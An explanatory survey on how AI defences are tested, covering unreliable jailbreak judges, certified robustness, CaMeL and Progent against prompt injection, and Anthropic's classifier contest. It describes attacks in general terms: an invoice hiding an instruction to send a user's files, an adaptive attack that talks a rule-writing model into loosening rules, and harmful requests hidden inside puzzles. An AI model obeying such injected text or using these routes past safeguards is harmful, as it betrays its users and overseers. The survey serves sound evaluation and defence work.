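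Attacks on language models can accidentally use inputs that the threat model doesn't allow. A user can only type text, but a gradient attack chooses the tokens directly, so it can use a sequence that no typed text would produce or special tokens that users can't enter. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that even widely used attack programs often fail to exclude such inputs. One program converts the attack to text and back to check that the tokens stay the same, but it misses cases where the end of the attack merges with the words that follow. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, a stricter filter lowered the success rate from 78% to 77%, so the mistake mattered little there. Beyer and colleagues recommend storing every attack as text that a user could send.

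### Mistaken judges

An attack on a chatbot may produce thousands of replies, so most researchers use a program to judge which are harmful.

Simple judges look for telltale words. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test that appeared to find many jailbreaks, but most were refusals that the judge flagged because they quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that such judges flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless replies. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed. The judge would flag 9 of them and about 297 of the 990 failures, so only about 3% of the reported jailbreaks would be real.

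A language model that reads the whole reply should do better. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested four such judges on replies to jailbreak attempts. The researchers used five attacks to put 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. People then labelled 6,642 of the replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the rest. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

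The researchers then selected 2,746 replies, half of them harmful according to the human labels, so that a judge that guessed would be right 50% of the time. The judges did little better than that on average. HarmBench's own judge was right about 45% of the replies that Llama 3.1 8B gave to unaltered requests, and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the score at which a judge flags a reply didn't solve the problem. Using several judges didn't solve it either, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

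The judges would probably do better on all replies, because StrongREJECT had already removed the obvious refusals, which make up most replies and which any reasonable judge gets right. The result applies only to replies that at least one judge considers harmful, but those are the ones researchers report as successes. It is less clear how many of StrongREJECT's own verdicts were wrong, because the paper counts 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones but gives the harmful share as 78% instead of 22%. The percentages are probably swapped, since the paper also reports that the most harmless rating was the most common.

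The labellers also counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. That is a reasonable test of whether the model refuses, but it doesn't show that an attacker got anything useful. Schwinn and colleagues cite earlier studies in which many supposed jailbreaks produced invented or useless instructions.

False alarms accumulate when an attacker makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 attempts is 63%. A test that counts a request as broken after the first flagged reply will therefore report many successes against a model that never complied. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks according to the judge, and the lowest after they corrected for false alarms. (Hughes and colleagues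 had reviewed Best-of-N's apparent successes by hand in their own tests, so this correction doesn't carry over to their figures.)

Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If half of all flagged replies are harmful, and the judge's errors are independent, five flagged replies give a 97% chance that at least one is harmful. But a judge that wrongly flags one reply to a request may well wrongly flag the next in the same way, so checking a sample by hand is safer. Beyer and colleagues propose checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence, and Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand.

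Judges can also miss real jailbreaks. Schwinn and colleagues cite a study in which attacks on the judges could make them classify every harmful reply as safe.

A tester can rely less on single verdicts by requiring an attack to succeed many times. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) counted a jailbreak as universal only if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in some area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. A few false alarms couldn't produce such a result, though a judge that misread most replies of a certain kind could.

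### Attacks that learn to fool the judge

Some attacks use the judge's scores to improve. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable ... Attacks*, trained a language model to write jailbreaks this way. The attacking model writes many prompts, the target replies, and StrongREJECT scores the replies for harmfulness. The researchers then train the attacking model to be more likely to write prompts like those that drew high-scoring replies, and repeat the cycle several times.

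The training rewards a high score whether the judge gave it for real harm or by mistake. Suppose one prompt gets a harmful reply that scores 0.7, and another gets meaningless text that the judge scores at 0.9. The training favours the second prompt, and in the next cycle the attacking model writes more prompts like it. An error that affected few replies at first can then affect many.

Some judges make errors like this. Limbach and colleagues found that one judge counted empty replies as successful attacks. Another gave high scores to the gibberish that a model protected by Circuit Breakers produces in response to harmful requests. Limbach and colleagues chose StrongREJECT partly because it scores such replies near zero, and they counted only replies that scored above 0.8 as successful attacks.

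One of the researchers also labelled up to 100 flagged replies by hand for each combination of attack and target, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. The largest reported error concerned an older attack called Inpainting, used against the Circuit Breakers model. The judge put its success rate at 36.7% of requests, but based on the human labels it was only 11.7%, an overstatement of 213%. This figure rests on one person's verdicts on 65 replies. Inpainting doesn't learn from the judge, so ordinary false alarms were enough to cause the error.

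The new attack still did considerably better than Inpainting after a correction based on the human labels, so it had learned to produce real harm. Scores from a second judge suggest that it may also have learned what StrongREJECT rewards. Against Circuit Breakers, on requests that the researchers had not used in training, the success rate under StrongREJECT was 25% for Inpainting and 72% for the new attack. Under HarmBench's judge, the rates were 50% and 60%. The gain could be so much smaller under HarmBench's judge because the new attack exploited StrongREJECT's errors, or because it turned partly harmful replies, which HarmBench's judge already counted, into fully harmful ones.

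### Errors in the attack

An attack program can have bugs too. In the first version of their attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, Zhang and colleagues measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture, so the total change could reach ten times the limit.

They now recommend using two separate programs, one to run the attack and save the altered pictures, and another to load those pictures and test them against the original defence and data. The second program should also compare each altered picture with the original and reject any that differ by more than the limit. A check inside the attack program might repeat that program's mistakes. If the program uses the wrong picture as the original, for instance, its check will also measure the change from the wrong picture. Saving the pictures also lets people look at them.

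The mistake may instead be in the attacker's copy of the defence. If the designers haven't released their code, the attacker has to rebuild the defence from a written description and may leave out something that matters. The attack then breaks only the copy. Rebuilding also takes time. According to Carlini and colleagues, Athalye's group spent five times as long rebuilding the defences from the 2018 conference as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask designers to release their code and the exact trained model they tested, with a single command that runs the whole defence on a given input. This makes the defence easier to break, but it also helps prevent mistaken reports of a break.

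A reported break may be inconclusive even when it uses the official code. The designers of Ensemble Everything Everywhere had reported somewhat better results with larger networks and longer training, but hadn't released those networks or the code for training them. Zhang and colleagues trained their own networks with the available code. Their results are strong evidence that the method is weak, but don't cover the designers' best version.

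### Small and inconsistent tests

Many claims about attacks compare success rates, for example between a new attack and an old one, or with and without a defence. These comparisons can be wrong even if every reported success is real. Beyer and colleagues note that the usual collections contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and that researchers often use fewer, sometimes only 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Another attack that succeeds on 55% of the same number of requests may be no better.

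Differences in the set-up can matter as much. Beyer and colleagues ran one gradient attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of settings, such as the format of the conversation and the precision of the model's numbers. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and was 47% without a system prompt. A designer who compared their own result for a defended model with someone else's result for the undefended model could report an improvement that came entirely from different settings. The choice of judge also affects the result. On more than five million replies, the success rates according to StrongREJECT and HarmBench's judge differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks.

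Beyer and colleagues also re-examined OpenAI's published comparison of its o1 model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They estimated from a graph that an automated judge had scored o1 as correctly refusing 274 of 313 harmful requests and Claude 247. If the models were equally robust, a difference at least that large would occur about 0.4% of the time. But based on human labels, the rates were 92% and 90%, and a difference that size would occur about 38% of the time. The judge had underestimated both models, but Claude by more. A larger test with the same judge would have made the mistaken conclusion look more certain. Beyer and colleagues add that OpenAI's larger internal tests still supported its overall findings.

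A small test is enough when the effect is large. If an attack succeeds on 45 of 50 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%, far above the near-zero rates many designers have claimed. If the claim is that no attack works, a single success refutes it, however small the test.

### Complete and partial breaks

A break is complete if the defended system is no more robust than it would be without the defence. If the defence still gives some protection, the break is partial, but the claim is false because the claimed figure was too high.

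Zhang and colleagues describe their attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere as a partial break. On CIFAR-10, for example, it reduced accuracy from 62% to 11%. This refutes the designers' claim, but the attack still failed on some pictures. Since 11% is an upper bound, a better attack could break the defence completely.

To tell the two apart, a tester has to run a strong attack on the undefended system as well. If an attack succeeds on 50% of requests with a filter and 80% without it, the filter helped against that attack, though its designers were wrong if they claimed it would succeed on only 5%. If both rates are 50%, the filter did nothing to stop the attack. People deciding whether to use the filter need to know which of these happened, and they can't learn that from a report that says only that someone broke it.

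### Reproducing a break

Once testers save a working attack, other people can check it without trusting the testers. For an image classifier, they can measure the change to the picture and read the classifier's label in a few seconds, without knowing how the attacker found the change.

A jailbreak takes more care to verify. The testers have to record the prompt, the full reply, and the model's version and settings, and people have to read the reply to decide whether it was harmful. If the model's replies vary, the testers should also report how often the prompt works, since one failed repetition doesn't show that the first success was false. Companies also update or withdraw their models without notice. This is one reason Schwinn and colleagues used only models that anyone can download, on which a sceptic can repeat the attack years later.

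Failed attacks can't settle a claim in the same way, because repeating them confirms only that those particular attacks fail.

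## Can proof supply what testing cannot?

A proof can sometimes show that a picture has no adversarial example, which failed attacks can't do. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated set can succeed on a given input. For an image classifier, it usually guarantees that no change smaller than a certain radius will alter the label. As *DiffSmooth* (2023) points out, the guarantee holds whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

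A classifier's certified accuracy is the share of pictures that it labels correctly and for which someone has proved that no permitted change alters the label. It can't exceed the true robust accuracy, because every picture it counts really is safe. Accuracy under attack, by contrast, can't fall below the true figure. Together these give

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

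Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured a lower and an upper limit on the robustness of one CIFAR10 classifier, with changes of up to 8 levels out of 255 to each colour value. A verifier, a program that looks for proofs of robustness, certified 35.84% of the pictures. The classifier got 36.69% right under AutoAttack. In every 10,000 pictures, 3,584 are provably safe and 6,331 have a known error. For each of the other 85, it is unknown whether a better proof would show that the picture is safe or a better attack would fool the classifier.

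A certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that if a model is confidently wrong about a picture, a certificate guarantees that it will stay wrong about every similar one. They also distinguish robust models from certifiable ones. A model may be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it, and a simple model may have exact certificates that cover too small a range of changes to be useful.

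### Proving that a label cannot change

One way to prove robustness is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a colour value is 107 and the attacker may change it by up to 8, so it lies between 99 and 115. If the network doubles the value and subtracts 200, the result lies between −2 and 30. Networks commonly replace negative results with zero, which leaves a range of 0 to 30. If the correct label's lead over its rival is 50 minus this result, the lead lies between 20 and 50. Because the lead can't reach zero, no permitted change to this value alters the label, and we know this without having to test each possible value.

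This method, called interval bound propagation, is fast but can overestimate how much a signal varies. Suppose two signals inside the network both equal the colour value, and the network subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but the method treats the signals as if they varied independently, so it gives a range of −16 to 16. Such errors build up from layer to layer, and the final range is often too wide to prove anything.

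A complete verifier avoids these errors by dividing the problem into cases. Each unit that replaces negative numbers with zero is either on or off, and once the verifier fixes every unit's state, the network becomes a linear function. But if 100 units could each be on or off, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. Verifiers can rule out many combinations at once, but Brau and colleagues explain that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

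Other designers build the network so that the proof is easy. They limit its Lipschitz constant *L*, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. If distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the certificate is

$$\text{radius} = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The √2 is there because one change can lower the top score and raise another at the same time. If *L* is 1 and the two highest scores are 3.0 and 1.6, the radius is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. One run of the network is enough to calculate the radius.

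Getting a small *L* and a large lead in the same network is difficult. Designers can find an upper limit on *L* by multiplying the constants of the network's layers, but for an ordinary network the product is usually far too high, so the certified radii are tiny. They therefore keep each layer's constant at 1 or below and train the network to give the correct label a wide lead. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, certified at comparable radii. A transformer's attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so there is no fixed limit on how much they can enlarge a small change.

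### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that works with a network of any design. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs each copy through an ordinary classifier, and takes the most common answer. The noise on each colour value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. The "smoothed" classifier always returns the most probable label under this noise.

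Let *p* be the probability that the ordinary classifier gives a noisy copy the top label. An attacker who changes the picture by δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap. If the top label covers nearly all of the old cloud, it must also cover a good part of the new one. Cohen and colleagues worked out the case most favourable to the attacker, in which the copies with other labels all lie as far as possible in the direction of the attacker's change. Even then, the probability of the top label is at least

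$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse. The top label is certain to win as long as this probability exceeds one half, so the certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. The program uses 100 noisy copies to guess which label will win, then draws 100,000 new ones to find a lower limit on *p*. Suppose σ is 0.5, all 100,000 copies get the same label, and the defender wants 99.9% confidence. The lower limit is the value of *p* at which such a unanimous vote would have had only a 0.1% chance:

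$$p^{100{,}000} = 0.001 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.99993, \qquad R = 0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.99993) \approx 0.5 \times 3.81 \approx 1.9$$

In a picture with 3,072 colour values, a total change of 1.9 can shift every value by about 8 levels out of 255. After a total change of 1, the top label would still have a probability of at least 96%.

The rule of three comes from the same reasoning, but it fails when an attacker draws inputs from a different source. Sampling works here because the defender chooses the noise, so the samples come from exactly the distribution the theorem describes. The attacker can influence the draws only by changing the picture, which the theorem allows for.

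The guarantee still has drawbacks. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. The radius also grows very slowly with the number of samples. Going from 100,000 unanimous copies to a billion would raise it only from 1.9 to about 2.8, and if 1,000 of the 100,000 copies got a different label, it would fall to about 1.1. Everyday predictions need far fewer copies, but an attacker can push the vote close to a tie and make the program decline to answer.

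More noise allows larger certificates but hides more of the picture. With σ at 0.25, the ImageNet classifier labelled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly, and its certified accuracy was 49% for total changes of up to 0.5. For changes of up to 2, the best certified accuracy at any noise level was 19%.

The theorem assumes nothing about the ordinary classifier, so it holds whether or not that classifier masks its gradient. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used this freedom to clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a picture generator trained to remove noise, before classifying it. At the time, this gave the best certified results on CIFAR10 and ImageNet for limits on total change. PixelDefend had also cleaned pictures before classifying them, but smoothing doesn't share PixelDefend's weakness, because the guarantee comes from the noise and the vote, not from an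 attack failing.

### Certified and measured accuracy

Melis and colleagues trained a network to be both accurate and easy to certify, using an adversarially trained network of the same design as its teacher. The table compares the two networks. The last column is the share of pictures for which there is neither a proof that the certified network is robust nor a successful attack on it.

| Pictures | Largest change to a colour value | Teacher under attack | Certified network under attack | Certified network, proven | Undecided |
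|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 (of 1) | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66% |
| CIFAR10 | 2/255 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31% |
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95% |

The teacher did better under attack in three of the four tests, but its certified accuracy was about zero in all of them. The verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten pictures within its time limit of 1,000 seconds. On CIFAR10 with the larger attack limit, we know only that the teacher's true robust accuracy is between about 0% and 42%.

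The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for CIFAR10 at 8/255 is 40.39%, achieved by SortNet, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also describes Lipschitz methods as the clear leaders in this test. The best accuracy under AutoAttack with the same images and limit is 73.71%, which is 33 percentage points higher and comes from the adversarially trained network that leads the RobustBench table.

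These figures come from different networks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how many adversarial examples AutoAttack has missed. Much of the gap comes from the accuracy designers give up to make a proof possible. SortNet labels only 54.84% of unaltered pictures correctly, so its certified accuracy could not exceed that even with a perfect verifier. The certified network that Melis and colleagues trained labels 53.69% correctly, compared with 73.55% for its teacher. A better attack might also lower the 73.71%. But verifiers are unlikely to supply a useful lower limit for a much larger network, because they already fail on the teacher, which has only seven layers.

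Designers have made progress with larger certified networks. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales Lipschitz networks to about a billion parameters. It reports certified accuracy on ImageNet 8% above earlier work for total changes of up to 1, and 3% above for changes of up to 36/255.

### Rounding errors

A proof covers only what follows from its premises, and these certificates assume that computers calculate exactly. In practice, computers store a number such as one third to about 16 significant digits and round off the rest. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) exploited this rounding in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* to find adversarial examples inside certified radii.

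Jin and colleagues began with linear classifiers that choose between two labels, where a simple formula gives the exact distance from a picture to the point at which the label changes. If rounding makes the computed radius slightly too large, the certificate covers a thin layer of pictures that the classifier mislabels. Ordinary gradient attacks can't find these pictures, because the difference may be in the thirteenth decimal place. Jin and colleagues moved the picture almost to the edge of the computed radius by the shortest route towards the other label. They then sampled the nearest numbers that the computer can represent until one changed the label.

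If the guarantees were sound, the attack should never have succeeded. It succeeded on more than 50% of random linear classifiers, on up to 23% of attempts against a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and on up to 15% against a small neural network that a leading verifier had certified. Jin and colleagues measured the size of each change with ordinary computer arithmetic, which may round the size down. When they used a stricter measurement that can never understate the size, the success rates were lower but still above zero.

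The designers had claimed a mathematical guarantee, which a single counterexample refutes. Most of these pictures would make little practical difference, since an attacker who can change a picture by the full radius could probably change it slightly more. But the errors aren't always tiny, and Jin and colleagues could sometimes still succeed after subtracting 0.1 from the certified radius as a safety margin. Their remedy is to calculate with ranges that always include the true value and certify only the smallest radius in the range.

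### seL4 and Spectre

Larger proofs can also leave out something that matters. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what each program can read and change. In 2013, Murray and colleagues proved that seL4 prevents programs from getting information that the security policy denies them. The proof took 200,000 lines for a system of about 8,700 lines of code. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) recounts that an attack called Spectre later violated this confidentiality guarantee.

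Processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and starting on them early. If that work depends on a secret, it can change how long later operations take, and an attacker who measures the time can infer the secret. Murray and colleagues reasoned correctly, but the property they proved did not cover timing. Böhme explains that a proof shows only that certain properties hold in a particular model of the system under certain assumptions.

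Adding timing to the proof would be complicated. Designers could rule out the early work that Spectre exploits. They could also block a related attack, Meltdown, by making the processor's use of fast memory independent of secrets. But processors use many other shortcuts that might depend on a secret, and manufacturers will invent more. A proof of confidentiality would have to cover all of them.

Herley and van Oorschot conclude that nobody can rigorously prove that a real system is invulnerable to all attacks, because a proof concerns a formal model, and only observation can show whether the real system matches it. Böhme accepts this but thinks researchers can keep narrowing the gap between model and system, because each attack on a verified system reveals a missing property or a false assumption that they can correct. Attacks are therefore useful even against systems with proofs, as one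 would expect from Herley's argument about assumptions, but they don't show how many missing properties remain.

### Privacy proofs and audits

Privacy researchers combine proofs and attacks in much the same way. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients' records, and an attacker wants to find out whether a particular person's record was among them. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result. In its simplest form, a training procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two sets of records *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and for any set *S* of possible results,

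$$P\big(M(D)\in S\big) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(M(D')\in S\big)$$

Here ε measures how much can leak. If it is 1, no result can be more than *e*, or about 2.7, times as likely with the record as without it. Designers usually meet the limit by adding random noise during training, and they prove that ε stays below some value. (Randomised smoothing has its origins here. Cohen and colleagues note that Lecuyer and colleagues first proposed it as a defence under the name PixelDP and derived its first guarantee from the mathematics of differential privacy.)

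An auditor can attack the same procedure to find a lower limit on ε. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with a certain record and 1,000 without it, then runs an attack to guess which models were trained with it. The attack flags 400 of the models trained with the record and 10 of those trained without it. The ratio is 40, so ε appears to be at least ln 40, or about 3.7. Allowing for sampling error lowers that limit to about 3.

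If the hospital had a proof that ε was at most 1, something must be wrong, and it may well be the program. The proof applies only if the program limits each patient's influence on the model before adding noise. If a programming error makes it limit only the average influence of a group, one unusual patient can have far more influence than the proof allows. Checking every line of the proof wouldn't reveal this error, because it is in the program.

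An audit that finds little leakage doesn't show that little is leaking, since a better attack might find more. But the audit tests the program that people actually run, which the proof alone doesn't do.

### Defining a harmful answer

A classifier can be certified partly because a program can check whether a label has changed and measure how much the picture differs from the original. To certify that a chatbot never gives a harmful answer, someone would need an equally exact rule for sorting every possible reply into harmful or harmless.

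Böhme argues that an attacker can satisfy any such rule while defeating its purpose. One of his examples, though he uses it for a slightly different point, is a Google tool that let Android users crop their pictures. The tool would have passed a test that checked only the cropped picture, but in 2023 researchers found that the file still contained the part users thought they had removed, such as a credit card number.

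Harm is harder to define than cropping. The same facts about a poison can help a doctor or a murderer. Several replies may each be harmless but together amount to harmful instructions. An attacker can also ask for an encoded reply that no list of forbidden words would match. A designer could define a harmful reply as one that a particular judge model flags, but a proof would then cover only the judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

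Even a narrow, exactly defined rule can fail to achieve its purpose. If the rule is that a reply must not contain a certain password, an attacker may still be able to extract the password one letter at a time or in disguised form.

### Filters weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a limit on filters that screen users' prompts before they reach the model. For some language models, no filter with less computing power than the model can block the harmful prompts while letting innocent ones through.

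Suppose an attacker locks a harmful request inside a mathematical puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter doesn't. If other users send harmless messages in the same kind of puzzle, the filter can't tell the harmful message from the harmless ones, so it has to block them all or accept them all. This argument relies on the puzzle having no shortcut, which is the sort of unproven assumption that ciphers also depend on.

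The theorem assumes that the filter cannot simulate the whole model, which the paper considers realistic because a filter as large as the model would take a lot of computation to run. It also assumes that the filter accepts nearly all the prompts from some source of innocent ones. Without this requirement, a filter that blocked everything would be perfectly secure. The theorem establishes only that some models have this problem, and the paper acknowledges that the model in its proof may behave in a contrived way.

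The paper also claims that filtering without access to the model's internals is impossible in principle. That is true if it means that no such method can work for every model. A given filter may still work on a given chatbot, because the chatbot may be unable to solve puzzles that the filter can't. The theorem does rule out a general proof that a filter that needs little computing power can make any model safe. A designer who wants a guarantee therefore has to assume something about the model, give the filter more computing power or access to the model's internals, or guarantee something other than the absence of harmful prompts.

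### CaMeL

For agents, designers can guarantee something about actions instead of text. Programmers took a similar approach to SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and a database runs part of it as a command. They largely stopped this by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the user's text. Narisetty and colleagues explain that this doesn't work inside a language model, because ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data. The separation therefore has to come from outside the model.

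Debenedetti and colleagues designed an agent system called CaMeL in 2025 to provide the proof of robustness that testing cannot. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A "privileged" language model sees the user's request and plans the work, and a "quarantined" one reads untrusted text but can't use any tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan. It tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against a security policy.

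Suppose a user asks the agent to email their accountant the total of the latest invoice. The privileged model writes a short program that finds the invoice, gets the total, looks up the accountant's address and sends the email. The invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. This instruction may change the quarantined model's output, but that output can only be a value for the total. The privileged model never reads the hidden instruction, and its program has no step that sends files.

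If the plan had taken the recipient's address from the invoice, the attacker could have supplied a false one. The interpreter would have recorded that the address came from untrusted text, so the policy could have blocked the email or required the user to approve it.

CaMeL therefore guarantees that untrusted text can't add actions to the plan, and that the agent won't take an action that the policy forbids for data from that source. This holds even if the attacker completely controls what the quarantined model returns. The guarantee depends on the user's request being trustworthy, the policy being right, the interpreter having no bugs, and every piece of data having the correct label. If the user pastes a stranger's text into the request, CaMeL will treat it as trusted.

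CaMeL's drawbacks are fairly small compared with those of other guarantees. According to figures that Narisetty and colleagues cite, the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and no injection within the threat model succeeded against CaMeL. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the gap in completed tasks will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

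CaMeL isn't designed to prevent harm that consists only of text, so the invoice could still make the agent report a false total or give the user a misleading summary. Some tasks also require the agent's actions to depend on untrusted text, such as adding a meeting to a calendar when someone requests one by email. The agent then has to ask the user for approval, and the user may get into the habit of approving everything.

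Information can also leak indirectly. Suppose a plan loads a web page once for every email from the user's bank. The page's owner can count the emails by counting the visits, even though the agent never sent their contents. CaMeL's designers themselves demonstrated two working leaks of this general kind. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* adds the problem that an injection, such as text an attacker has planted in a database, can pass from one agent to another. If the second agent treats the first one's message as a trusted request, the injection reaches the model that makes the plans.

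### Testing Progent

A design that limits actions still needs testing, because its premises may be false and its policy may allow too much. Narisetty and colleagues found that researchers had mostly tested such systems with static attacks, the method that had made many earlier defences look strong. Their June 2026 adaptive test of Progent, a rule-checking program, is preliminary and has not been peer reviewed, and their company builds similar security tools.

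Narisetty and colleagues tested a version of Progent in which a language model writes the rules and can loosen them as the agent works. Their attack targeted this model by presenting the malicious action as a routine step the user had already approved. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but an attacker who can change the rules doesn't need to defeat that code.

On average, this adaptive attack succeeded less often than the benchmark's fixed attack, but the results varied by application. Its success rate was lower on messaging tasks (4.2%, against 10.8% for the fixed attack) but higher on banking tasks (3.7%, against 1.9%). The paper describes this 1.8-point difference as within one standard deviation, but the standard deviations it reports are 0.7 and 1.3 points. The difference could still be chance, because the test had only eight user tasks per application and three runs. On office tasks,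 no attack succeeded even without Progent, so that third of the test provided no evidence about the defence.

Progent also had much greater drawbacks than CaMeL had shown in tests by CaMeL's designers. With Progent, the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many language-model calls per task. Both results may partly reflect the small model that Narisetty and colleagues used to run the agent and write the rules.

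They didn't try an attack that uses only actions the rules allow. If an agent may pay invoices, for example, an attacker could send it a false invoice. Progent would correctly apply its rules and let the payment through.

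## What can be claimed for a defence that nobody has broken?

Banks, phones and web browsers protect data with ciphers that nobody has proved secure. Cryptographers trust these ciphers because many skilled people have long tried and failed to break them, under conditions that gave them a good chance of finding a flaw. AI defences are rarely tested under such conditions.

### AES and SIKE

In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers to propose a cipher for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It accepted fifteen public designs. Cryptographers around the world then attacked them, and the designers of rival ciphers had an incentive to look hard for flaws in each other's work. In 2000 NIST chose the design by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and others have been attacking it ever since.

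Those attacks have partly succeeded, which shows how much margin is left. The version of AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers practise on versions with fewer rounds. Without special assumptions about how the keys were chosen, their best shortcuts against these versions reach seven rounds, and they need more resources than any real attacker has. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger found a way to recover the key of the full cipher about four times faster than by trying every key. Strictly speaking, this refutes the claim that no attack beats trying every key, but even with the shortcut, a machine that tries a trillion keys a second would need about 3 billion billion years.

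SIKE shows the danger of relying too much on how long a scheme has gone unbroken. It was designed to let two computers agree on a secret key even if an attacker had a quantum computer. Cryptographers had proposed the scheme behind it in 2011, and SIKE had been in another public NIST competition since 2017. Microsoft offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a small version. In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE in the competition for further study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack on a version meant to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key. The attack recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core.

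The attack on SIKE relied on a theorem from 1997, so the means of breaking SIKE had existed throughout its life. Most of the confidence in SIKE came from a general problem that still looks hard, but SIKE also revealed extra information that made its own problem much easier. In 2017, Christophe Petit had used that kind of information to attack modified versions of SIKE, though not SIKE itself. Years of failed attacks are weaker evidence of security if few of the attackers know the mathematics that turns out to matter.

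AI defences lack most of what AES had. Developers often change a defence within months, and each change makes earlier failed attacks weaker evidence about the current version. They also tend to withhold details, though under Kerckhoffs's principle a defence shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. Nobody has found an equivalent of removing rounds from AES, which would let testers measure how close an attack on a weakened copy comes to defeating the real defence. The known margins are also far smaller than AES's, at hours of work or hundreds of dollars.

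### Two years of attacks on one defence

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the most heavily tested defences for a language model. They are filters that check a user's requests and the model's replies, and block those that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that language models write from a "constitution", a list of rules describing forbidden and permitted content.

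*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month contest in which people tried to get a protected Claude model to answer ten forbidden questions. The researchers invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one method that worked on all ten questions. They estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs and participants' own reports.

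Nobody won the full prize, though Anthropic paid $95,000 for partial successes. To count, a reply needed at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, but nine met it on more than six. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would still show a worrying gap. His objection seems right for a user who needs one answer. Sharma and colleagues chose the stricter goal because they think someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon.

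The version they tested was also impractical, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. They then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but tested it only with automated attacks. The protected model refused more than 95% of those attacks, compared with 14% without the filters.

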